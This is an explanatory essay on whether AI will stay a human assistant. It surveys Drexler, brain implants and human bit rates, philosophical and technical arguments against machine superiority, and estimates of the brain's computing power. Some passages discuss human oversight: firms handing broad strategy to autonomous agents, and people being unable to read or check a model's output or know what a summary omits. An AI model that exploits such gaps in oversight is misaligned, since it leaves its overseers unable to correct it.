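Drexler considers the argument that competition would force people to hand over strategic decisions to computers "surprisingly weak", because people could use superhuman advice and security systems while still making those decisions themselves. This is a good answer for a government that has a week to decide, but it is less convincing for a trading firm whose rival acts without waiting for human approval. Drexler also accepts that comprehensive services could build fully independent agents for anyone who wanted them, unless something prevented it.

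Four years later, in a retrospective also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler judged that his model fitted events "quite well", although language models had turned out very differently from anything he had expected. The coding agents now on sale provide evidence for both sides. An agent that fixes a bug and stops is the kind of product he described. But customers evidently like software that acts without asking at each step, and the technology does not require them to keep their instructions narrow. Unlike "fix this bug", an instruction such as "run this company at a profit" hands most of the strategy to the software. For the partnership to last on Drexler's terms, people would have to go on withholding such broad instructions, even when they could get richer by giving them.

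### Joining brain and computer

If slow human decisions threaten the partnership, another solution is to make people more capable. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably a much easier route to superhuman ability than building a mind from nothing. People's minds already contain solutions to the hardest problems, he argued, so building on them should be easier than learning how they work and then making a machine that does the same. He counted computer networks and better interfaces as progress along this route. He also wanted decision-support programs to take guidance from their users as well as inform them.

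The argument depended on the assumption that engineers would have to understand the human mind to match it. Developers of language models have since made great progress without that understanding by training systems on human writing. The artificial route has therefore proved easier than Vinge had reason to expect.

Vinge's more ambitious proposals involved direct links to the brain, and he gave their rough speeds in bits per second. One bit can pick between two options, and each further bit doubles the number of options, so ten bits can pick one from 1,024. Vinge thought that a link of even 100 bits per second would greatly help people who had lost the ability to communicate after a stroke. At that rate, surgeons might not need to choose the neurons precisely, because the patient could learn to use whatever connection they made.

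A link into the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, or 10,000 times as much. To build one, engineers would need to know the fine structure of the visual system and position an enormous number of electrodes with great precision. Adding a fast new channel to those the brain already has would be harder still, and Vinge was sure that simply inserting a grid of receivers would not work. He suggested that the brain might have to develop around the device, and proposed experiments on animal embryos.

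The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the full merger of brains and computers central to his forecasts. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that microscopic robots would travel through the brain's capillaries and exchange signals with its neurons. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) describes the result as extra layers of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that does much of human reasoning, running on remote computers. The output of these layers would seem like a person's own thoughts rather than advice from someone else.

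Kurzweil expects the artificial part of a combined mind to keep growing until it does nearly all of the thinking. It is debatable whether the human partner would survive this. Vinge found the idea attractive, but wondered what fellow-feeling a greatly enlarged mind could have for the mind it grew from. He also worried that amplifying human minds would create "a rather sinister elite", since people inherit competitive instincts that a newly designed machine might lack.

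There may also be a limit on the human side of the link. In 1951, Fitts and colleagues suspected that people take in new information at a "rather low" maximum rate. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology, estimates the information rate of human behaviour by counting how many different things a person could have done in a given time. A fast typist, for example, produces about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's output is about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister found figures of the same order for speech, video games and memory contests, although the senses gather roughly a billion bits per second. They concluded that a person with a brain implant would still communicate at about 10 bits per second and might as well use a telephone.

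The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied, in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025), that the estimate leaves out the rapid, mostly unconscious control of movement, such as the corrections that keep a walker upright. The result also depends on which differences between actions the researcher counts. For example, the calculation includes a typist's choice of letters but not variations in the force and timing of the keystrokes.

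These objections matter more to a theory of the brain than to someone discussing a tax law with a computer, because balance and the force of a keystroke add nothing to the discussion. Kurzweil could better reply that Zheng and Meister measured what people do, while an artificial layer inside the process of thought would not have to send everything through deliberate action. But nobody has shown that such a layer can work, and the estimate is strong evidence against the more modest hope that a faster connection to computers would let people keep up with them.

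Results from implants so far are consistent with the low figure. In 2024 Neuralink reported that its first volunteer, who is paralysed below the shoulders, had reached 8 bits per second when moving a cursor by thought. Its engineers managed about 10 with an ordinary mouse. In 2023 a Stanford team decoded the attempted speech of a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly, at 62 words a minute. At five characters per word and one bit per character, that is about 5 bits per second, and somewhat less in practice because the system got roughly a quarter of the words wrong. These devices restore abilities that illness or injury took away, but none gives its user a faster connection than a healthy person already has.

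The electrodes may not be the obstacle. Another company, Paradromics, reported in 2025 that its implant had transmitted more than 200 bits per second from the brains of sheep. The test measured how well a computer could identify sounds that researchers played to the sheep. It therefore shows how quickly a device can read signals from hearing, but is little evidence of how quickly a person could think of something to tell a machine.

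Getting information from the computer to the person is a more pressing problem for anyone who has to supervise a computer's work. A language model that writes 100 tokens (words or parts of words) per second would produce 4,500 words a minute, at about three-quarters of a word per token. Marc Brysbaert, a psychologist who reviewed studies of reading speed in 2019, estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, a person would need about 19 minutes to read what the model wrote in one. In an eight-hour day without breaks, they would get through about 25 minutes of its output, and a company can run thousands of copies of the model at once.

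A brain link that delivered the text instantly would save little of that time if the reader still had to understand it at the usual speed. Choosing between plans requires much less information. Picking one of 1,024 takes 10 bits, which a person could express in about a second after deciding, so people can communicate fast enough to give the kind of direction Drexler has in mind, but deciding sensibly takes much longer. The model could shorten its 4,500 words to a one-minute summary, but it would then be selecting which 95 percent to leave out, and the reader could not tell from the summary whether anything important was missing.

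## The view that computers will not surpass people in the ways that matter

Many who expect a lasting partnership accept that machines will become better than people at most mental work. Other writers reject that premise and expect computers to remain assistants, either because computers cannot become anything more or because ability alone would not put them in charge. Some of these writers argue from logic and philosophy, and others from the mathematics of learning, the faults of current systems or how slowly institutions change.

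### Gödel's theorem

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) believed he had a proof of this view. He relied on a theorem about formal systems that Kurt Gödel had published 30 years earlier. In a formal system, every proof starts from fixed axioms and follows fixed rules. For any such system that includes simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence that amounts to "this sentence cannot be proved in this system". If the system proved the sentence, it would prove something false. So if the system is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, the sentence is true but the system cannot prove it.

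Lucas argued that any machine working by definite rules corresponds to a formal system, so there is a truth that the machine cannot produce but that a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see. If engineers added that truth to the machine's axioms, they would have a different machine with its own Gödel sentence.

The usual reply is that the person can prove only that if the system is consistent, the sentence is true, and the machine can prove that too. To show that the sentence is true, the person has to know that the system is consistent. If the system describes the person's own mind, they have to know that their own reasoning contains no contradictions. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas answered that people treat their contradictions as mistakes and correct them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose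 Argument about Gödel's Theorem* describes a different objection by Paul Benacerraf, that a system that captured the human mind might be so complicated that nobody could construct its Gödel sentence.

The physicist Roger Penrose offered a new version in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994):

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all of my mathematical reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F is sound. Adding the assumption that I am F gives a larger system, F′, which must be sound as well.
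3. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that sentence.
5. But if I am F, my reasoning under that assumption is the reasoning of F′, which both can and cannot reach the sentence. The supposition in step 1 must be false.

Critics mostly attack step 2, since mathematicians sometimes accept flawed proofs. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the flaw 11 years later. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct such errors, and that his argument concerns only what they regard as "unassailable". The computer scientist Drew McDermott found that term too vague for this defence to work.

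Few specialists now accept either version. *A Note on the Lucas Argument* calls the argument "a thoroughly dead horse", but people still make similar ones. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) applies one to language models, arguing that each training step produces a new finite system with its own undecidable propositions.

Even a sound version of the argument would give little reason to think that computers will remain assistants. Lucas admitted that the question the machine cannot answer is "niggling" and even trivial, and that a machine might do better than a human mind in nearly every other respect. A machine with no other weakness would be broadly superhuman. Lucas also accepted that a sufficiently complicated construction might answer the Gödel question correctly. He would then call it a mind rather than a machine, but it could still replace a human worker such as a town planner.

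### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle asked readers to imagine him alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he cannot read. He looks up the shapes in the book, copies out the shapes it prescribes and passes them back. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he understands neither the questions nor his answers. A computer running a program also manipulates symbols by rule, so Searle concluded that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding.

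The best-known objection to Searle's argument is that he is only one part of the system, and that the whole room, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle replied that he could memorise the rulebook, do everything in his head, and still not understand a word. The critics then say that his head would contain a second system that did understand. Philosophers have not settled the matter, partly because they disagree about what understanding is.

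People can judge whether computers could assist with mental work without settling whether the room in Searle's thought experiment understands Chinese. Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so his argument is about what lies behind the answers and doesn't limit how good they can be. If the rulebook diagnosed illnesses better than any doctor, patients would have reason to consult the room whether or not anything in it understood medicine. Searle's point could still matter to people who think that a judge, for example, must understand what a prison sentence means to the prisoner.

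### Skill, bodies and complex systems

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the Berkeley philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers' performance would be limited. He attacked the assumption that intelligent behaviour consists of applying rules to facts. A beginner learning to drive may follow a rule about when to change gear, but an experienced driver responds to the sound and feel of the car without consulting a rule. In Dreyfus's view, such skill comes from having a body, needs and a place in a human culture. He argued that programmers who tried to write down all this background as facts would never finish, because they would also need rules for deciding which facts mattered in each situation, and then further rules for applying those rules.

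Dreyfus was largely right about the AI of his time, which depended on rules and facts that programmers wrote by hand. Machine learning avoids much of the difficulty, since nobody has to state the rules that a trained network comes to follow. Language models have learned a great deal of common sense from text, without having bodies. Dreyfus's argument still has force for skills that are never written down, such as a nurse's ability to notice that a patient looks wrong, but it gives little reason to expect a permanent limit on work that people already do by reading and writing.

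Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith have tried to establish a limit that also covers learning machines. Saba (2022), in a review of their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, called their argument perhaps the strongest ever made against "strong AI". Landgrebe and Smith (2026) restate it in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They argue that human intelligence comes from a complex system, a living body in a changing environment, and that mathematics can model such systems only partially. Since computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models, they conclude that no program can reproduce what these systems do.

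They argue that machine learning cannot help because complex systems are "non-ergodic". In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They take a simple exception from a paper on economics by the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Across many players, the average rises by 5 percent a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original stake. After 20 rounds that began with £100, the average across all possible players is about £265, while a player with ten wins and ten losses has £35.

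Landgrebe and Smith warn that real complex systems, unlike the gamble, are not easy to calculate. They argue that the past of such systems is not a fair sample of their future. A learning system is guaranteed to perform well only if the situations it is used in come from the same distribution as its training data, and human life keeps producing situations from outside that distribution.

One response is that the brain obeys the laws of physics, so a powerful enough computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith, who are materialists, reply that nobody could obtain the necessary model, which would have to include the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that they show only a practical impossibility, with current mathematical techniques, and not a logical one.

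Landgrebe and Smith's argument has a more serious gap. A machine can do better than a person without reproducing one, as Stockfish does at chess without a model of a grandmaster's brain. The lack of a guarantee also does not imply failure, since doctors treat patients with no guarantee that next year's will resemble last year's. Landgrebe and Smith believe that the human brain can respond adequately to situations that nothing has prepared it for. If so, at least one physical system can do this, and they do not establish that only brains can.

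Landgrebe and Smith also consider evidence from tests. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, found material flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138 problems it examined, and signs that models had seen some of the solutions in training. Landgrebe and Smith say that a flawed test does not prove their thesis. They acknowledge that models still make measurable, if more modest, progress on tests designed to prevent such leaks, which counts somewhat against their expectation that models will fail on new material. In a footnote they call language models "very effective and efficient" for software engineering if people review the output carefully. That supports their view of AI as an assistant, at least for now.

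### A proof about learning from data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues claimed to prove that building a system with human-like cognition by learning from data is computationally intractable. This means that the resources needed grow impossibly fast as the problem gets larger. Guerzhoy describes and disputes the proof in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024).

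The learner in the proof receives pairs of situations and human behaviours. It has to find a program, no longer than a given size, that produces acceptable behaviour in new situations slightly more often than chance. Suppose there are 1,000 possible responses to a remark and ten would pass as human. A random choice succeeds 1 percent of the time, and the program only has to beat that by a margin that does not shrink too quickly as situations become more complex. This is a very low standard, so a proof that no learner could meet it would be impressive. It runs as follows:

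1. Assume that some method can quickly find such a program.
2. Take a puzzle that theorists already consider intractable, called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies strings of 0s and 1s, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some small, fast program predicts every label, or no small program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which.
3. Give the strings and labels to the learning method as if they were situations and behaviours. If the program it finds beats a coin toss on fresh strings, a perfect predictor exists. If it does not, none exists.
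4. The method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly. Since nothing can, the method does not exist.

Guerzhoy objects to step 3. The method had to learn from human behaviour, but the puzzle's data may come from any source that a computer can sample quickly. A method could learn from human behaviour and still fail on the puzzle's data, because human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for example, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar. If the method must instead learn from every possible source, the proof works but shows only that some patterns are unlearnable, which computer scientists had known for decades.

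Guerzhoy illustrates the error by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The same reasoning would then prove that no machine can learn to classify the photographs, which machines learned to do years ago, or even to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Success with one collection does not strictly refute a claim about how difficulty grows with size, but telling dark pictures from bright ones is easy at any size.

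Repairing the proof would require a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. The proof would also have to allow for the assumptions built into particular learning systems, which make some patterns much easier for them to find. Another possible repair is to look for some part of human behaviour that nobody could learn to predict. Messages that someone encrypts by hand with a secret random key are a trivial example, but a machine would hardly need to predict them to do a lawyer's work. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human-like AI is possible, so the question remains open. Even a repaired proof would apply only to imitating people by learning from their behaviour, and a program can surpass people at a task without imitating them.

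### The weaknesses of present systems

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. One of his arguments is that their errors compound because they write one token at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer would be right about 37 percent of the time, and a 5,000-token answer less than 1 percent.

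LeCun's arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from them. Developers have since trained models to work through a problem at length, notice mistakes and start again. If his formula described such models, the extra reasoning would have made them worse. Yet in July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing full proofs in ordinary language.

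LeCun also argues that text conveys too little about the physical world, and that machines need "world models" to predict the results of their actions. This may well be true of a household robot, but it is less clearly true of a system for drafting contracts. LeCun expects machines to surpass people eventually by other methods, so his criticism of language models does not imply that computers will always be assistants.

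The psychologist Gary Marcus has criticised neural networks since the 1990s for failing outside the range of their training. In one demonstration, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, which end in 0. When he gave it an odd number, it changed the final 1 to a 0. A child would have seen that the task was to copy. Marcus concluded that networks need to be combined with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules.

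Current AI systems avoid many failures of this kind by writing and running computer code. Marcus can reasonably take this as support for his remedy, but it also means that the weaknesses of a network alone no longer determine what the whole system can do. His broader complaint, that systems which succeed at hard tasks still fail unpredictably at easy ones, has held up better.

Forecasts based on present methods have a poor record, even when they describe those methods accurately. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* gives the example of the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the engineer Michael Osborne, who in 2013 expected automation to depend on programmers planning for every contingency. Generative AI then made much of that planning unnecessary. A future method might similarly remove today's weaknesses, but this is not guaranteed.

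### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades and under human control. Their argument does not depend on any fault in the machines.

People who hold this view focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and think people owe their power much more to tools and institutions than to their brains. They therefore think the usual debate makes the wrong comparison, and that AI should be compared with people who can use AI. In their view, AI is not more intelligent than those people in any useful sense. They also distinguish capability from power, because someone must grant power. A program might draw up a better health budget than any official, but it cannot spend any money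 until the ministry lets it.

Under this comparison, people avoid being surpassed partly by definition. In the earlier example, a radiologist who accepts every answer from a more accurate program matches the program's score but adds nothing. The distinction between capability and power is more useful because it identifies a choice that institutions can make. They may not keep making that choice under pressure from competitors, which is the same difficulty that Drexler faced.

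Narayanan and Kapoor's later guide to *AI as Normal Technology* repeats two predictions that could count against them if wrong. They do not expect AI to meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think chess is unusual in rewarding vast amounts of calculation, and that good forecasters are already nearly as accurate as the available information allows. The prediction about persuasion looks riskier, because a program can hold thousands of conversations at once and learn which arguments work.

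They argue that change will be slow because developers have to turn a capable model into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to rearrange their work. For example, factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came after about 40 years, when owners had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

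Safety concerns also slow adoption. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had been using the doctors' conclusions. Narayanan and Kapoor add that much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, and that society limits how fast anyone can experiment on people.

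In a 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan reported that his team had tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen sharply while reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. A score of 70 percent can mean that a system always succeeds at the same 70 percent of tasks, or that it may fail at any task 30 percent of the time. A company can automate those tasks in the first case, but in the second it needs someone to check everything.

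Narayanan also divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product for which someone is accountable. Writing the code was perhaps a third of the work. If a project took 30 days and AI made the coding ten times faster, the ten days of coding would shrink to one, and the project would still take 21. He therefore expects knowledge workers to become more like crane operators, who control a machine that does the heavy lifting. More and more of their work would be specifying what they want and supervising the result.

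The crane comparison leaves out a difficulty that Bainbridge identified in automated plants. A crane operator can see where the load is going, but someone supervising a machine's reasoning may not be able to tell whether it has gone wrong. The forecast also assumes that deciding and delivering will remain human work. If AI systems became good at those too, the 21 days would shrink further and people would have less to supervise.

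The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes that objection on a larger scale. It predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and become so capable that arguments about what it cannot do will be irrelevant. Narayanan replies that many obstacles lie outside the machine. Testing a new medical treatment can take thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years, however clever its inventor. This is persuasive for medicine, but a good deal of mental work, such as tax advice, doesn't require clinical trials, so the delay there could be much shorter.

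Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that the arrangement will be permanent. They concede in their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement, and in the original essay they decline to predict what would come after the world it describes. Their evidence is a good reason to expect human control to last longer than the machines' capabilities alone would suggest, but it does not show that those capabilities have a limit.

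## Whether computers already match the brain in raw capacity

A shortage of computing power was once a good reason to doubt that machines would ever think as well as people. Many of the best-known predictions addressed this doubt by estimating how many operations per second the brain performs and when computers would match that rate. The estimates of the brain's speed differ by factors of thousands or more, but large computers now exceed most of them.

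### Scaling up from the eye

Hans Moravec built vision systems for robots, so he started with a part of the nervous system whose work he knew how to program. The retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, treated each signal as the detection of an edge or a movement, repeated about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, so to match the retina a computer would need

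1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave Moravec 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, for the whole brain.

Both steps are open to challenge. The retina does more than detect edges and movement; it can also anticipate motion and signal that something expected is missing. Neural networks that predict its output more fully use perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. The ratio of brain to retina also ranges from a thousand to a million, depending on whether one compares volume, neurons, connections or energy use. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalled that he had earlier scaled up by neuron count and got 10¹³, a tenth of his later answer.

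Moravec checked his later estimate of the brain's capacity against Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's special-purpose chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. Nobody had measured that efficiency, so the comparison is consistent with his estimate but doesn't confirm it.

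### Counting the connections

Ray Kurzweil counted the brain's parts instead. Kurzweil (1992), in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

This is 200 times Moravec's figure. In *Brain limits*, Merkle assumed ten times as many connections but only ten impulses a second, and got 10¹⁵ × 10 = 10¹⁶. The two totals are close because the differences in the assumptions nearly cancel.

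The firing rate matters most here. Individual neurons can fire hundreds of times a second in a burst, but Joseph Carlsmith thinks the average is probably between once a second and once every ten seconds. At that rate, Kurzweil's count of connections gives at most 10¹⁴, the same as Moravec's answer. By the time he published *The Singularity Is Nearer* in 2024, Kurzweil had lowered his own estimate to 10¹⁴.

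A lower firing rate doesn't establish that computers already match the brain, because these counts treat each signal as one simple calculation. Dettmers (2015) argued that the brain does several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more computation than that, because proteins and local voltages inside a neuron process a great deal of information even when the neuron doesn't fire.

### Four ways to set a budget

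Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, asked how much arithmetic would be enough for a computer to do everything the brain does, which is a slightly different question. He compared estimating this amount to planning a brick bridge by studying an old steel one. An engineer might learn that 100,000 bricks are enough without learning the minimum number needed.

The method Carlsmith trusted most models the signals that brain cells send one another. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. At 0.1 to 1 signals per second each, they carry about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. The simplest model of a signal's effect takes about one operation, and Carlsmith allowed up to 100 in case that model is too simple. This gives a budget of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Modelling whether each neuron fires produces the same range, with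 10¹¹ neurons at 100 to a million operations per second each. He thought learning would probably fit within this budget. Other signals, such as chemicals that spread between cells, seemed too slow, imprecise or rare to add much.

Carlsmith's second method was the one Moravec used, which scales up from a part of the brain that computers can imitate. With the newer models of the retina, this gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ operations per second. Carlsmith also tried the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. A network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories uses about 10⁹ operations per image, or 10¹⁰ per second at ten images a second. If fully human recognition took 100 times as much, or 10¹², and occupied between 0.01 and 0.1 percent of the brain's capacity, the whole brain would need 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶. Carlsmith described his inputs for this calculation as "very made-up".

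The third method is based on the brain's energy use. Erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. An ideal computer that erased one bit per operation could do no more operations than that on the same power. The brain may not compute in that way, so matching its work could require more operations than this, but several experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that it requires far fewer.

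Carlsmith discussed the fourth method, communication, only briefly. AI Impacts, a research group, estimated that between 2 × 10¹³ and 6 × 10¹⁴ signals cross the brain's connections each second. In a standard test in which supercomputers search a large network, the machines had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each connection they could follow per second. Applying that ratio to the brain gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* defends the approach by arguing that the number of connections in a large computer has to grow faster than the number of processors. But Paul Christiano, an adviser on Carlsmith's project, compared the brain's communication with that of a single 2017 graphics chip and found the chip at least as good, which would suggest 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less for the brain.

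Carlsmith's best guess was 10¹⁵, with a plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. He put the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ at under 10 percent. In the full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates.

It also gives two good reasons to treat any such estimate as uncertain. First, the worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. Second, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simple, old microprocessor. They could observe and alter every part of it, but the methods did not reveal how it processed information. Researchers who use these methods on the brain may well be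 missing something there too.

### The split in 1992

Specialists had already disagreed this widely in August 1992, at a workshop on how to build a thinking machine held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation. Vinge reported that the participants generally agreed that a mind could exist without a biological brain, but disagreed about how much hardware would match a brain. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were within three orders of magnitude of it. The majority accepted Moravec's estimate that equal hardware was ten to forty years away. Another minority suspected that a single neuron does far more than most people assumed, in which case computers might be ten orders of magnitude short.

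These positions can be turned into rough numbers using the fastest machine on the first Top500 list of supercomputers, in June 1993, which was one of Thinking Machines' own and ran at about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. A machine three orders of magnitude faster would run at 6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, near the bottom of Carlsmith's plausible range. One ten orders of magnitude faster would run at 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, close to the level he thought unlikely to be necessary. Nearly three decades of neuroscience had not resolved the disagreement between the two minorities, but it mattered less because computers had improved so much.

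Vinge wrote that if the pessimistic minority were right, hardware might stop improving in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work, and superhuman machines might never arrive.

### One chip and one cluster

Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to its specifications. The leading AI supercomputer in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, according to a survey by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues. Nvidia rates chips of that generation at about 10¹⁵ operations per second each, so Colossus could perform roughly 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second.

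| Operations per second for one brain | Brains per B200 | Brains per Colossus |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (low end of the plausible range) | 225 | 20 million |
| 10¹⁴ (retina, scaled by size) | 22 | 2 million |
| 10¹⁵ (more likely than not enough) | 2 | 200,000 |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ (neurons × connections × 200) | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| 10¹⁷ (high end of the plausible range) | 0.02 | 2,000 |
| 10²¹ (less than 10 percent chance of needing more) | 0.000002 | 0.2 |

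One chip is therefore roughly level with the brain, ahead of it by some estimates and behind by others. A cluster is far ahead on every row but the last, which would take about 450,000 B200s to match. Companies were planning clusters of about that size in 2025. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, roughly estimates the world's AI computing in 2025 at 10²² operations per second. At 10¹⁵ per brain, this equals the capacity of ten million brains, or about one for every 800 people.

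These figures somewhat overstate the machines' capacity, because manufacturers report peak speeds that real programs rarely reach. The peak also depends on the precision of the arithmetic, and the B200 is four times as fast with 4-bit numbers. The brain is still much more energy-efficient. A B200 draws about 1,000 watts, as much as 50 brains.

### Why equal hardware did not bring equal ability

Moravec argued in the late 1990s that computing power limited the pace of AI progress. Vinge expected the hardware to arrive first, because the software would take many false starts and experiments, and Kurzweil also warned that raw speed would not automatically produce human-level intelligence. Vinge and Kurzweil were right about this. Moravec was also right that AI would improve as researchers got faster machines, because creating the software took so much computing power.

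Modern AI software is made by training, which takes far more computation than running the finished software. One image classifier that Carlsmith discusses needed about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture and about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. Training GPT-3, a language model released in 2020 that was far from an all-round expert, took about 10²³ operations. A computer running at 10¹⁵ operations per second would have needed 10⁸ seconds, or more than three years, to train it. Colossus could do the same number of operations in about eight minutes at its peak rate.

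Moravec foresaw part of this. He expected large factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, to do the learning and then copy the results into the robots. A machine as fast as one brain may be able to run a skilled program but be much too slow to produce one.

Training also depends on data and a good method. Someone who hears 20,000 words a day for 20 years hears about 146 million words. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, or around 11 trillion words, about 77,000 times as many. Adding processors does not give a computer whatever allows people to learn language from so few words. Buying more hardware in 2010 would not have been enough to build today's language models either, because nearly all of them rely on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017.

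A count of operations also doesn't measure memory. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes. A B200 holds about 0.19 terabytes, so storing that much would take more than 500 chips, even though one chip would be fast enough by his estimate. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its synapses. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program had to recreate the simulated brain's anatomy at every step.

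Moving data can be a worse bottleneck than storing it. The B200 can fetch about 8 × 10¹² bytes per second from its memory, and it can do about 280 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. A language model writing a single reply needs only about one operation for each byte of its 16-bit parameters, so over 99 percent of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused. Companies use more of that capacity by producing many replies at once, which helps them serve many customers but does not make one reply much faster.

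### From a brain estimate to a date

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague of Carlsmith's at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to include training in a forecast. Her "biological anchors" report proceeded roughly as follows:

1. Estimate how much computation a machine with the brain's abilities would need to run.
2. Estimate how much it would take to train such a machine.
3. Project how much training computation developers will be able to afford, given chip prices, spending and improvements in algorithms.
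4. Find the year in which the third number reaches the second.

The second step is the hardest. Epoch AI explains that Cotra treated the brain as proof that some amount of "training" can create general intelligence, but there are several ways to define how much training the brain received. Her lifetime anchor counts the brain's computation from birth to age 32, which is about 10⁹ seconds. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations per second, the total is 10²⁴ operations. Cotra adjusted this upward because machines are often much less efficient than their natural counterparts. CeSIA reports that her median for this anchor was about 10²⁸ and that she gave the anchor a weight of only 5 percent. Her caution was sensible, since outside estimates suggest that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, some 20 times the unadjusted figure.

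Her evolution anchor counts the computation in every animal's nervous system since the first neurons, nearly all of it in tiny nematode worms. Another anchor uses the size of the human genome. The three she weighted most heavily start with a neural network of roughly the brain's processing power and estimate the training it would need by extrapolating from smaller networks. They differ in whether the machine must learn to plan over seconds, weeks or years.

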